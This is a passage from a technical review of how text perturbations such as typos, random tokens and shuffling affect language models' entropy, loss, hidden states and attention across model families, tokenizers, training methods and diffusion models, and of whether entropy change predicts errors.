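| Keyboard typos | 5.908 | 7.194 | 6.963 | 0.514 | 0.796 | 0.852 |
| Random tokens | 4.806 | 8.569 | 10.238 | 0.179 | 0.577 | 0.669 |
| Random words | 4.674 | 7.376 | 8.561 | 0.205 | 0.569 | 0.661 |
| Synonyms | 4.212 | 5.427 | 6.069 | 0.130 | 0.421 | 0.543 |
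| Shuffled window | 4.372 | 6.016 | 6.929 | 0.111 | 0.387 | 0.507 |

As random character substitution increases from 30% to 50%, output divergence keeps rising while NLL falls. Typos show the same pattern. This can happen because NLL depends on how predictable the scored text is, while output divergence depends on what the model writes next. One different token early in a continuation can change everything after it, so output divergence can be high without a large change in any single distribution. Neither measure shows whether ΔH is positive or negative.

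To compare hidden states, Chan and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let A and B be matrices of clean and perturbed activations at one layer, with one row per token and each column shifted to average zero. Then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when A and B are identical, but also when B is A with every row rotated in the same way. Such a rotation would wreck a model whose weights did not match it, so a high CKA does not guarantee that later layers can still use the activations. Chan and colleagues removed the five coordinates with the highest variance first, so that these would not dominate the result.

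CKA generally fell as perturbations grew stronger. It was lowest for random characters and typos and stayed fairly high for shuffling. Some of this difference comes from retokenisation, which misaligns the rows of the two matrices that CKA compares. Shuffling and random token substitution avoid this problem because they keep the number of tokens fixed. The perturbations ranked differently on intrinsic dimension. At higher rates, character edits and typos lowered it in the early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other perturbation.

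### Attention entropy and output entropy

Attention entropy, the spread of a head's attention, can change independently of output entropy. A head might spread its attention over ten words that all point to "cygnet", leaving the prediction confident, or attend to a single ambiguous word, leaving it uncertain. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), attention entropy rose towards the end of generation in every model, while output entropy fell from 0.528 to 0.002 in a DeepSeek model and rose in Gemma and Qwen models.

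Chan and colleagues measured how 30% perturbation changed attention entropy in all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2. They also used clean text or random repeated text to score how strongly each head performed certain functions. Heads with higher induction scores tended to have larger increases in attention entropy, with rank correlations from 0.27 for random characters to 0.61 for shuffling. For scores measuring attention to the previous token, the correlations ranged from −0.20 for synonyms to −0.67 for shuffling. These correlations compare heads with one another, so they do not show whether a given type of head spread or narrowed its attention overall. They also do not show that the change in attention harmed the predictions.

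### Restoring clean activations

Chan and colleagues also used activation patching, as Garg and Beck did on corrupted prompts, but they restored the output of one attention head at a time. They calculated

recovery = 100 × (patched − perturbed) / (clean − perturbed)

where each term is the NLL of that run. With a clean NLL of 3.92 and a perturbed NLL of 8.57, a patch that lowers NLL to 8.10 recovers about 10% of the loss. They patched only the runs with random tokens and shuffling, which keep positions aligned.

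Recovery correlated most strongly with a head's copying score, which measures how often the head raises the logit of the token it reads. Across heads, the rank correlation with NLL recovery was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. These correlations were 0.73 and 0.51 after averaging the results for each head and accounting for its layer and the size of its weights. Copying heads may still matter for some other reason, since a generally influential head would also produce high recovery.

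Induction scores had a correlation with NLL recovery of −0.15 for random tokens and −0.02 for shuffling. Stronger induction heads had larger increases in attention entropy, but restoring them did not produce greater NLL recovery. Selecting the heads whose attention changed most would therefore have misidentified the source of the damage.

At a 30% rate, the HotFlip attack raised NLL above the level for random tokens at the same positions by 1.2 to 2.5 nats, depending on the model, but raised output divergence by only 0.03 to 0.07. In the smallest GPT-2, the attack also lowered CKA and raised intrinsic dimension more than the random tokens did. Much of the attack's strength comes from trying many replacements. Mean NLL was 8.52 for random tokens, 8.91 with one gradient-selected candidate per position, and 11.65 with 100 candidates. The comparison with HotFlip did not include patching.

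### Comparing GPT-2 with Qwen2.5

On clean text, the GPT-2 models had a mean NLL 0.592 nats higher than the Qwen2.5 models. Chan and colleagues therefore compared how much NLL rose from each family's baseline. The table gives the rise for GPT-2 minus the rise for Qwen2.5, so a negative number means GPT-2's predictions worsened less.

| Perturbation | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | +0.052 | −0.695 | −0.962 |
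| Keyboard typos | +0.096 | −0.519 | −0.822 |
| Random tokens | −0.154 | −0.860 | −1.302 |
| Random words | −0.053 | −0.135 | −0.236 |
| Synonyms | −0.020 | −0.042 | −0.070 |
| Shuffled window | +0.108 | +0.299 | +0.263 |

By this measure, GPT-2 is more robust to random tokens and less robust to shuffling. Without the baseline correction, GPT-2 looks worse under 5% random tokens, by 0.438 nats. Random tokens also changed the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states more in GPT-2, even though its NLL rose less.

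Vocabulary size may explain part of the gap for random tokens. When a token is drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, any model's average loss on it is at least ln V nats. This minimum is 10.82 for GPT-2 and 11.93 for Qwen2.5, if the two small models share the 3B version's vocabulary. If NLL includes the random tokens, replacing half the text could account for about 0.55 of the 1.30 nats observed between the families. Chan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They caution that the families differ in tokenizer, model size and training, and give no uncertainty estimates for the adjusted differences.

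### Why the layer that shifts most need not cause the damage

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, separate three meanings of the claim that a layer is responsible for a failure:

- **Sensitivity:** the perturbation changes the layer's vectors more than those of other layers.
- **Causality:** restoring the layer's clean vectors rescues the answer.
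- **Repair:** training a small correction at the layer rescues the answer.

The researchers tested five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on school mathematics problems with typos, text-scanning errors, swapped homophones and similar noise. To measure a layer's sensitivity, they averaged its vectors over all positions, separately for the clean and perturbed inputs, and calculated 1 minus the cosine between the two averages.

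In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, this divergence started high and fell by between 21% and 60% by the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, it started low and grew with depth. The growth was stronger in larger Qwen2.5 models. Divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.59 times that in the shallowest third in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 4.10 times in the 14-billion-parameter model.

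Llama's last layer shifted more than Phi-3.5's, but Llama kept more of its correct answers. Under three further kinds of typo, divergence at the last layer was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. Llama kept 87% to 90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, while Phi-3.5 kept 60% to 72%. Cosines are not fully comparable between models, because a few dominant coordinates can keep a cosine near 1.

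The layers that shifted most were not the ones where patching helped most. Restoring a single layer rescued the most answers at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama. The rank correlation between how far a layer diverged and how often restoring it rescued an answer was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. The other three models failed a basic check, because restoring all their layers at once rescued at most 67% of the failed answers. One of these, Gemma, had a positive correlation of 0.39.

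Part of this mismatch follows from how transformers work. Later layers compute from the vectors they receive, so a fault near the start can keep spreading even if every later layer works normally. Restoring an early layer gives all later layers clean input, whereas restoring a late layer leaves the earlier ones corrupted, and the model's attention still reads from them as it generates each new token. Rescue would therefore tend to fall with depth in any model. In Llama, where divergence rises with depth, this alone would give a negative correlation between divergence and rescue.

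Phi-3.5 is harder to explain this way, because both its divergence and its rescue rate were high near the start. A correlation of −0.88 seems possible only if divergence drops almost immediately and then rises slowly through the remaining layers.

The size of a shift also doesn't indicate its direction. A large shift in the directions that entropy neurons use leaves the token ranking unchanged, whereas a small one from "cygnet" towards "duck" can change the answer. Inside an activation plateau, even a large change in direction barely affects the output, and later layers may undo an early shift, as in the two-phase repair that Garg and Beck describe. Divergence in late layers can still be a symptom of failure. In Phi-3.5, failed and successful examples had similar divergence through the first 15 layers, and the gap between them was largest in the last few.

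For the repair test, Labiosa and colleagues trained small adapters to answer noisy questions correctly by adjusting the attention weights in a few neighbouring layers. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on noisy questions for the three models whose results they considered interpretable.

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Worst group tested | Deepest group | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
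| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.6 | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −2.5 | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Unlike a patch, an adapter cannot supply the exact clean vectors. It applies a learned correction to every input, including clean ones, so each later layer receives vectors slightly different from its usual input. Labiosa and colleagues call this cascade disruption. On clean questions, the adapters had no effect before the layers they occupied but affected every layer after them, and the total change was largest for the earliest adapters.

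This explains why an adapter can fail where a patch succeeds, but it does not fully explain the table. If disruption of later layers were the only cause, adapters in layers 0 to 4 should do the most harm, but adapters in deeper layers did more. The paper's claim that its diagnostics pick out the worst layers for an adapter is therefore too strong for patching, which picked out the earliest layers. Across six groups of layers, disruption and accuracy change had rank correlations of −0.43 to −0.66 in the four models measured, none of them significant.

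In an earlier version of the test, one adapter appeared to improve Phi-3.5's accuracy by 7.3 points. That version cut answers off after 100 tokens and scored unfinished reasoning as empty, which favoured adapters that shortened answers. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

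## Differences between model families

Models in one family share most of their architecture, tokenizer and training recipe, so a difference between two families could come from any of these. The difference can also depend on the perturbation. Chan and colleagues found GPT-2 more robust than Qwen2.5 to random tokens but less robust to shuffling.

Tao and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 18 decoder-only models from nine families on noisy text. They measured JS divergence, so their results do not show whether ΔH is positive or negative.

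### Eighteen models on noisy text

Tao and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Phi, Mistral, DeepSeek and Yi families. They took 1,000 English sentences from five datasets, including news stories, Wikipedia articles and film reviews. They either replaced each character with a random one or deleted each word, in both cases with probability ε, and used 13 values of ε between 0 and 0.5. One random draw of the noise was enough, because a new draw changed the averages by less than 0.3%.

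At each rate, they averaged the JS divergence between clean and noisy predictions and subtracted it from 1. The result, which they call retained agreement, starts at 1 and falls roughly along the curve

1 − JS(ε) = A e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

The decay rate k sets how quickly agreement falls, and 1 − A is the plateau it approaches. With A = 0.6 and k = 5, agreement is 0.76 at a 10% rate and 0.45 at 50%. The fitted values of A ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. If JS divergence is in nats, it cannot exceed 0.693, so agreement cannot fall below 0.307. An A of 0.75 implies a plateau of 0.25, which would then be impossible. The curve summarizes the tested range and should not be extended beyond it.

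Tao and colleagues compared the 18 curves using the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation across models divided by the mean. They averaged the CV over all noise rates above zero. At a given rate, three models with agreements of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72 would have a CV of 2.3%.

| Measure of disagreement between models | Word deletion | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| CV of retained agreement | 2.0% | 4.8% |
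| Share of variance due to model identity | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| CV of JS divergence relative to its plateau | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| CV of the decay rate, with A removed | 5.3% | 15.2% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the top row, which account for the choice of models, are 1.4–2.3% and 3.3–5.8%. In a subset of eight models, keyboard typos, text-scanning errors and swapped neighbouring letters gave CVs of 4.6% to 5.5%, so the wider spread also occurs with errors other than random characters.

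Some of the gap between 2.0% and 4.8% arises because character noise does more damage than word deletion at the same rate. In the models that Tao and colleagues later retrained, JS divergence at a 10% rate started at about 0.17 for word deletion and 0.30 for character noise. If the standard deviation across models were a tenth of the mean in both cases, it would be 0.017 and 0.030. Dividing by the retained agreement, 0.83 and 0.70, would then give CVs of 2.0% and 4.3%, even though JS divergence varied across models by the same proportion in both cases. Measuring JS divergence relative to its plateau avoids much of this problem and narrows the gap, with CVs of 5.7% and 7.0%.

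The intraclass correlation (ICC) is better evidence that character noise separates the models. It is the variance between models divided by the total variance of the responses to individual sentences. The ICC is about six times as high for character noise, and uniformly larger responses can't explain this difference, because multiplying every response by the same factor leaves the ICC unchanged.

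Both ICCs are small because most of the variation comes from the sentences and random noise, but the models are not interchangeable. With an ICC of 4.6%, the spread between models is about 0.22 times the spread between responses within one model. Averaging over 1,000 sentences gives a standard error of about 0.03 on the same scale, so differences of this size are easy to detect. For a single sentence, knowing which model produced the response helps very little to predict it.

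### How much tokenizers explain

Tao and colleagues attribute the wider spread under character noise to retokenization, because a changed letter disrupts the token sequence more than a deleted word does. They measured this by token-edit distance, the number of token edits needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, divided by the length of the clean sequence. At a 10% rate, this distance was 0.11 for word deletion and between 0.66 and 0.71 for character noise with the GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama tokenizers.

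Across five tokenizer families and several rates, character noise produced 4 to 10 times the token-edit distance of word deletion, partly because it damages more words than word deletion does at the same rate.

The strongest evidence for the tokenizer's role comes from sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. Tao and colleagues also tested nine of these models and scored them on how well the similarity of two vectors matched human ratings. The CV across the models was 2.2% under word deletion and 14.2% under character noise. Within groups that shared a tokenizer, the CV under character noise fell to 5.6% and 8.6%. Those groups also shared a backbone network, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole drop.

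In a cleaner test, Tao and colleagues varied the noise, corrupting the same total share of characters in longer and longer blocks, which touched fewer words. As the blocks grew from 1 character to 12, the token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the CV across the embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. They also trained a character-level encoder, CANINE, in the same way as three encoders with ordinary tokenizers. CANINE has one token per character, so a typo cannot split a token. With 10% of characters corrupted, it kept 70% of its clean score, while the others kept 49% to 55%.

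The number of altered tokens is still only part of the cause. At the same token-edit distance, a word edit moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as a character edit did. A misspelt word usually retains some clues to its meaning that are lost when the word is deleted.

Tokenizers explain less of the variation among decoder-only models than the embedding results might suggest. The three tokenizers measured gave almost the same token-edit distance, and models with identical tokenizers differed widely. At a 10% character rate, JS divergence ranged from 0.241 for Llama 2 7B to 0.363 for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The seven Qwen2.5 models covered about 80% of that range, from 0.266 to 0.363.

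### Training on random token splits

A model's sensitivity to retokenisation (splitting the same text into different tokens) also depends on its training. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, using either the standard tokens or random splits. They then tested it on token sequences drawn uniformly from all those that spell the question.

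After standard fine-tuning, accuracy was 94.0% with standard tokens and 64.2% with random ones, a drop of 29.8 points. The next table shows how random splits during fine-tuning changed this drop. The rate is the number of splits per token, so a 20-token question gets 10 splits at a rate of 0.5.

| Splits used in fine-tuning | Rate | Accuracy, standard tokens | Change with random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
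| None | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

StochasTok, an existing method, repeatedly splits one token into two. It cannot split the token "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", for example, if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues introduced Uniform-K, which samples evenly from all token sequences with a given number of extra splits. The difference between the methods mattered more when an attacker searched for the most harmful tokens. Accuracy then fell to 6.1% after standard fine-tuning and to 69.6% after fine-tuning with Uniform-K.

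The losses were much smaller on tasks that do not depend on spelling. Steger and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten worked examples in the prompt, without further training, and used StochasTok to randomly split tokens in the final question only. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.3% on the letter questions, but only from 81.4% to 80.2% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Randomly splitting tokens in the worked examples as well reduced the loss on the letter questions from 11.5 points to 5.7.

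These results are all accuracies, so they do not show how entropy responds. But they show that a model can become far less sensitive to retokenisation while its architecture, vocabulary and test questions stay the same. So if one family resists typos better than another, its tokenizer is not necessarily the reason.

### Training objectives

Models may also respond similarly to noise because they share a training objective. Tao and colleagues tested this on eight encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, that had been pretrained with six different methods. Under word deletion, the encoders' decay rates ranged from 2.1 to 9.7, and their curves had a coefficient of variation of 14.3%.

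Tao and colleagues then gave every encoder the same contrastive training, using 50,000 sentence pairs and 5,000 steps. This training moves the vectors of matching sentences together and those of other sentences apart. Afterwards, the decay rates were all between 1.41 and 1.57, with a CV of 2.8%. Under character noise the CV also fell, but only from 29.7% to 13.0%. Because the encoders, noise and test stayed the same, this is good evidence that the training caused the curves to converge.

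The causal result applies only to encoders, because all 18 decoder-only models were trained with the same objective, predicting the next token. That shared objective may explain why they respond so similarly to word deletion, but this remains a hypothesis. Moradi and Samwald similarly suggested that XLNet might cope better with words that appear out of order because its training covers many possible word orders, but they did not test this by changing the training.

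Tao and colleagues retrained some of the decoder-only models on noisy text. Training on character noise cut their average JS divergence at a 10% character rate from 0.30 to 0.17, but it also made the models less alike. The CV under character noise rose from 4.9% to about 12%, even though smaller JS values alone would have lowered it. Training on noisy text can therefore make a model more robust without making it more like other models, and differences in training data could create differences between families.

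### Instruction tuning and model size

A comparison of model families can easily include the effects of other differences between the models, as the results for individual models show. The table gives the JS divergence for two families at a 10% character perturbation rate.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.241 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.285 | not tested |
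| Qwen2.5 3B | not tested | 0.306 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.266 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | not tested | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | not tested | 0.363 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | not tested | 0.362 |

The base Llama 2 7B and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B differ by 0.077. The two base versions differ by 0.025, so about two-thirds of the apparent difference between families disappears. In both families, the tuned version's predictions changed more than the base version's.

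The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models also moved further as their size increased, up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models are not necessarily less robust, because a model with more confident predictions can have a higher JS divergence even when noise changes its ranking of tokens in the same way. In the swan example, the swap from "cygnet" to "duck" has a JS divergence of 0.253 nats, but doubling every logit would raise this to 0.572 nats. Tao and colleagues did not check whether confidence explains the pattern.

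Under word deletion, larger models tended to have a smaller A and so a higher plateau of agreement, with a rank correlation of −0.66 between size and A across the models. Under character noise, A had no clear relationship with size.

Two instruction-tuned models can also start from different entropies partly because their developers tuned them differently. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured average entropy over up to 128 generated tokens after several methods of fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the differences were modest and varied across twelve benchmarks, although a method called DFT lowered entropy more often. The pattern also differed between models.

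### Clean entropy and scale

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured models' certainty on unperturbed text. They tested two Llama models, five Qwen models and Mistral 7B, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. They recorded the lowest next-token entropy each model reached as the context grew, which they call its uncertainty floor.

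Mistral 7B had the lowest entropy floor. Entropy settled within a few tokens of context, and models from the same family followed similar curves. Wikipedia text generally gave higher entropies than the instructions, but the models ranked in broadly the same order. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that family matters more than size, but they tested only one Mistral model and two Llama models, so they cannot separate a family's traits from those of individual models. They also describe Llama 3B inconsistently, reporting high entropy in the main text and low entropy across datasets in the supplement.

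The study interprets a low floor as a sign of good calibration, but measuring calibration requires comparing confidence with accuracy. Models with lower floors were more accurate on a task with ambiguous sentences, which is more informative, although the result is based on eight models. The study's internal measures, which included the floor and how widely activations spread, had correlations of −0.75 to −0.32 with scores on three standard benchmarks, and most were not statistically significant.

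The floor is also a poor baseline for ΔH, because a minimum reflects a model's easiest predictions. Those may include the last piece of a word split by the tokenizer, which is often nearly certain. A better baseline is the clean entropy at each position where ΔH is measured. Two models with the same floor could have very different clean entropies at those positions, and so different limits on how far entropy can rise or fall.

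Clean entropy depends partly on logit scale. Doubling the logits has the same effect as halving the temperature, so it can change ΔH considerably. Vocabulary size usually matters less, except when the perturbation draws random tokens from the model's own vocabulary. Families also differ in their internal entropy profiles, as Ali and colleagues found, and in activation size. Differences in activation size probably explain most of the differences in noise tolerance that Fornasiere and colleagues measured.

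### Diffusion and autoregressive models

All the decoder-only models above are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models instead fill in a masked answer over many steps, with every position able to attend to every other. The prompt stays fixed throughout, so this process never repairs typos in it, even though later words can clarify earlier ones.

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compared two diffusion models with autoregressive models of similar size, pairing LLaDA 8B with Llama 3 8B and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (science). The study applied five kinds of character noise at four rates and four kinds of word noise at three rates, giving 32 conditions with 200 questions each. The table shows the average share of clean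 accuracy that each model lost, with its clean accuracy in brackets.

| Test | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3 8B | Dream 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.9% (18.5%) | 40.8% (54.5%) | 34.5% (22.0%) | 33.3% (40.0%) |
| GSM8K | 30.6% (62.5%) | 47.0% (46.0%) | 37.4% (19.0%) | 31.5% (82.5%) |
| ARC-Challenge | 25.2% (86.0%) | 35.4% (84.0%) | 20.4% (81.5%) | 20.0% (90.0%) |

LLaDA lost a statistically significantly smaller share than Llama 3 on all three tests. Dream did not beat Qwen2.5 on any of them and was significantly worse on GSM8K. The p-values are probably too small, because the analysis treats the 32 conditions as separate observations even though many are the same noise at different rates. Still, the contrast between the pairs supports Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that diffusion does not guarantee robustness to ordinary noise.

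Relative losses can also hide a large difference in absolute accuracy. On TriviaQA, noise reduced LLaDA's accuracy by a smaller proportion than Llama 3's, but LLaDA then answered only 12.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.3% for Llama 3.

With 30% noise, the diffusion models' accuracy fell sharply but their confidence remained at or above 0.93, whereas the autoregressive models' confidence fell. Yadav and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer. Probabilities this high usually mean low entropy, so ΔH was probably small for the diffusion models, although they did not report it.

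The confidence scores are not fully comparable because a diffusion model scored each token with the rest of the answer visible, while an autoregressive model could use only the tokens before it. Later tokens often make earlier ones easier to predict, which would raise the diffusion models' scores. Yadav and colleagues therefore also used the probability LLaDA gave each token at the step when it committed to that token. With these scores, LLaDA's average calibration error fell from 0.433 to 0.385, still about twice Llama 3's 0.187, so the difference in scoring does not explain most of the gap.

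Yadav and colleagues also searched for short token sequences that lowered accuracy when added to a TriviaQA prompt. The best sequences found lowered accuracy by 0.44 for Llama 3 and 0.25 for Qwen2.5, but by only 0.05 for Dream, and they slightly raised it for LLaDA. The search was erratic on Dream and LLaDA, which are diffusion models, because it estimated each gradient from a single randomly masked answer. Averaging over more masks might work better, and Yadav and colleagues limit their claim to this kind of short attack.

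A linear classifier identified corrupted tokens from the hidden states of all four models with over 93% accuracy. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the models detect the noise but fail to handle it when generating an answer. But recognising that a word is damaged is easier than recovering the intended word, so the failure could still begin before generation.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured output entropy under masking, noise, rotation and permutation in several model families. Cetoli reports entropy only for word replacement. Fornasiere and colleagues compared dropout with noise, but they scored the models' answers rather than measuring entropy.

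Other studies use the word entropy for different quantities. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) tested question-answering models on four perturbations, including word deletion and shuffling. These models pick the start and end of an answer in a passage of up to 384 tokens, so their entropy measures uncertainty about two positions and cannot exceed 2 ln 384, or 11.9 nats. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) compared Llama and Qwen models by the entropy of their answers to several versions of a prompt. This entropy measures how often the final answer changes, so a model could score zero even if its next-token predictions became much less certain.

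### A fair comparison

A study that filled this gap would need to control for each of the differences above.

| Difference between models | Control |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | perturb the text before tokenizing it, report token-edit distance, and score the same clean continuation |
| Vocabulary size | draw replacement words from one shared list |
| Clean entropy | compare predictions with similar clean entropy |
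| Logit scale | repeat the analysis with a temperature fitted to each model |
| Activation size | scale noise to each vector's RMS, and match the angles of rotations |
| Instruction tuning | compare base models with base models, and tuned with tuned |
| Model size | test several sizes from each family |

Averaging ΔH per token would still favour some tokenizers. Suppose two models process the same clean 100-character continuation after a perturbed prompt. One tokenizer splits it into 20 tokens, with an average ΔH of 0.30 nats, and the other into 25, with an average of 0.24 nats. The first average is 25% higher, but the total ΔH is 6 nats for both models, or 0.06 nats per character. Dividing the total by the number of characters therefore gives a fairer comparison.

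A researcher can correct for logit scale by finding the temperature that gives each model the lowest NLL on separate clean text, then using it for both the clean and perturbed runs. If one model's logits are exactly twice another's, its fitted temperature will also be twice as high, so the correction will remove the difference between them. But that difference may be real overconfidence that affects users, so researchers should report the results at T = 1 as well as the corrected ones.

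Models should be compared on typos in two ways. Altering the same share of characters for each model shows how the models handle the same typing mistakes. Matching the token-edit distance shows how they respond to equally large changes in their tokenized input. Adding correctly spelled text with random token splits, which Steger and colleagues used, would help separate the effect of the tokens from that of the spelling.

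Every model should also receive exactly the same perturbed text. Researchers usually write their own perturbation code, and small differences in it make their results hard to compare. *perturber* (2026), a software library with 68 text perturbations, addresses this problem. For example, the code that Tao and colleagues used to delete words also tidied the spaces between them, which could change the tokens before it deleted anything. They therefore tidied the clean text in the same way. *perturber* works on text, so researchers who perturb activations would still need to publish their own code.

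A comparison of families needs several models from each one. Five of the nine families that Tao and colleagues tested had only one model, and seven of the 18 models were from Qwen2.5. Their ICC therefore measures differences between models, not between families. Adding more sentences would make each model's average more precise, but testing whether differences between families are larger than those within them would require more models per family.

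## When entropy predicts failure and when it does not

Comparing ΔH across model families would show which family becomes less certain under a perturbation. It would also show which family makes more mistakes, but only if errors tend to occur when entropy rises.

### Four outcomes for one prompt

Suppose a prompt contains "A young swan is a" with a harmless typo, so the right answer is still "cygnet". The table lists four predictions a model could make. On clean text, the model gives "cygnet" a probability of 0.7 and the other three words 0.1 each.

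| Entropy and answer | "cygnet" | "bird" | "duck" | "chick" | ΔH (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Steady, wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Higher, right | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.392 |
| Higher, wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.392 |

Each value of ΔH occurs once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so ΔH can't identify an error in a single case. It can still be useful on average if errors are more common when entropy rises, but real models sometimes break that pattern. In the diffusion models that Yadav and colleagues tested, confidence stayed high on noisy text while accuracy fell sharply. When Cetoli replaced words in models' answers, entropy rose in all 19 models, yet many of the answers were still correct.

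A ΔH near zero may mean that the model recovered the intended word, switched confidently to a wrong one, or ignored relevant evidence. If a researcher changes "young" to "male", the answer should change from "cygnet" to "cob", but a model that keeps giving "cygnet" a probability of 0.7 has a ΔH of zero. JS divergence would show that the prediction had not changed, but both measures can be similar for a correct change to "cob" and a mistaken change to "duck". The researcher therefore has to decide in advance whether an edit should change the answer.

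### When entropy should rise

A model should sometimes become less certain when its input is perturbed. Suppose a researcher blanks out "young", and in such sentences "cygnet" follows 40% of the time and the other three words 20% each. A model that flattens its prediction to match these frequencies has an average NLL of 1.332 nats. A model that keeps "cygnet" at 0.7 has an average NLL of 1.524 nats, so its predictions are worse even though its entropy is steady. A robustness test that penalised any rise in entropy would rank the worse model higher. Accuracy would not separate the two models, because both have "cygnet" as their top prediction, which is correct 40% of the time.

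Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, does separate them. The model that keeps "cygnet" at 0.7 is right only 40% of the time, a gap of 0.3, while the model that flattens its prediction has no gap. To measure this over many predictions, researchers usually sort them into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

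where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Good calibration on clean text does not guarantee good calibration on perturbed text, because confidence has to fall as fast as accuracy. In Liao's shuffling experiment, calibration error rose in two models and fell in one.

Calibration also differs from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. If another model gives its right answers 0.99 and its wrong answers 0.95, it is overconfident, but a threshold of 0.97 would identify every wrong answer.

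### Testing whether ΔH predicts errors

A direct test would start with questions that a model answers correctly on clean text, perturb each one, and record ΔH and whether the answer is still right. ROC-AUC, which Garg and Beck used for their hidden-state classifier, would then measure how well ΔH separates failures from successes. Suppose ΔH is 0.5, 0.3 and 0 nats for three failures and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 for three successes. The failure has the higher ΔH in seven of the nine failure-success pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. The other two pairs both involve the failure with a ΔH of zero, a confident error.

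A good AUC would not be enough to justify measuring ΔH, because the model may have been less certain about some questions before they were perturbed, and clean entropy alone might predict which ones it gets wrong. The test should compare a classifier that uses only clean entropy with one that also uses ΔH, on the same questions. It should also include a classifier that uses only perturbed entropy, because a deployed system that receives a misspelt prompt has no clean version from which to calculate ΔH.

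The final comparison needs new questions and new kinds of perturbation. For example, a researcher could train the classifiers on typos and deleted words, then test them on synonyms and shuffled sentences. Computing AUC separately at each perturbation strength also helps, because mixing light and heavy noise can inflate it, as may have happened with Garg and Beck's classifier. Sample size matters too, since an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 failures and 100 successes.

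No published study seems to have tested ΔH in this way. The closest is *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which combines entropy with a measure of how far predictions shift under perturbation. On ambiguous questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the combined score predicted failures with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for entropy alone. On adversarial inputs, it reached 0.79, compared with 0.66 for self-consistency, which measures how often repeated answers agree. Four perturbations per input worked about as well as eight, and a single perturbation was only slightly worse.

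These results suggest that perturbing a prompt can reveal errors that entropy on a single run misses. But they show the combined score at its best, because the study selected the inputs on which that score beat each competing method by the most. The sensitivity term measures how far the distribution moves, which is closer to JS divergence than to ΔH, so it could detect confident errors that ΔH misses.

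*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports AUCs on unperturbed text for length-normalised entropy, which adjusts a model's uncertainty for the length of its answer. These AUCs indicate how well entropy alone predicts failure, without perturbing the input.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.574 | 0.504 |
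| DROP (reading) | 0.606 | 0.667 |
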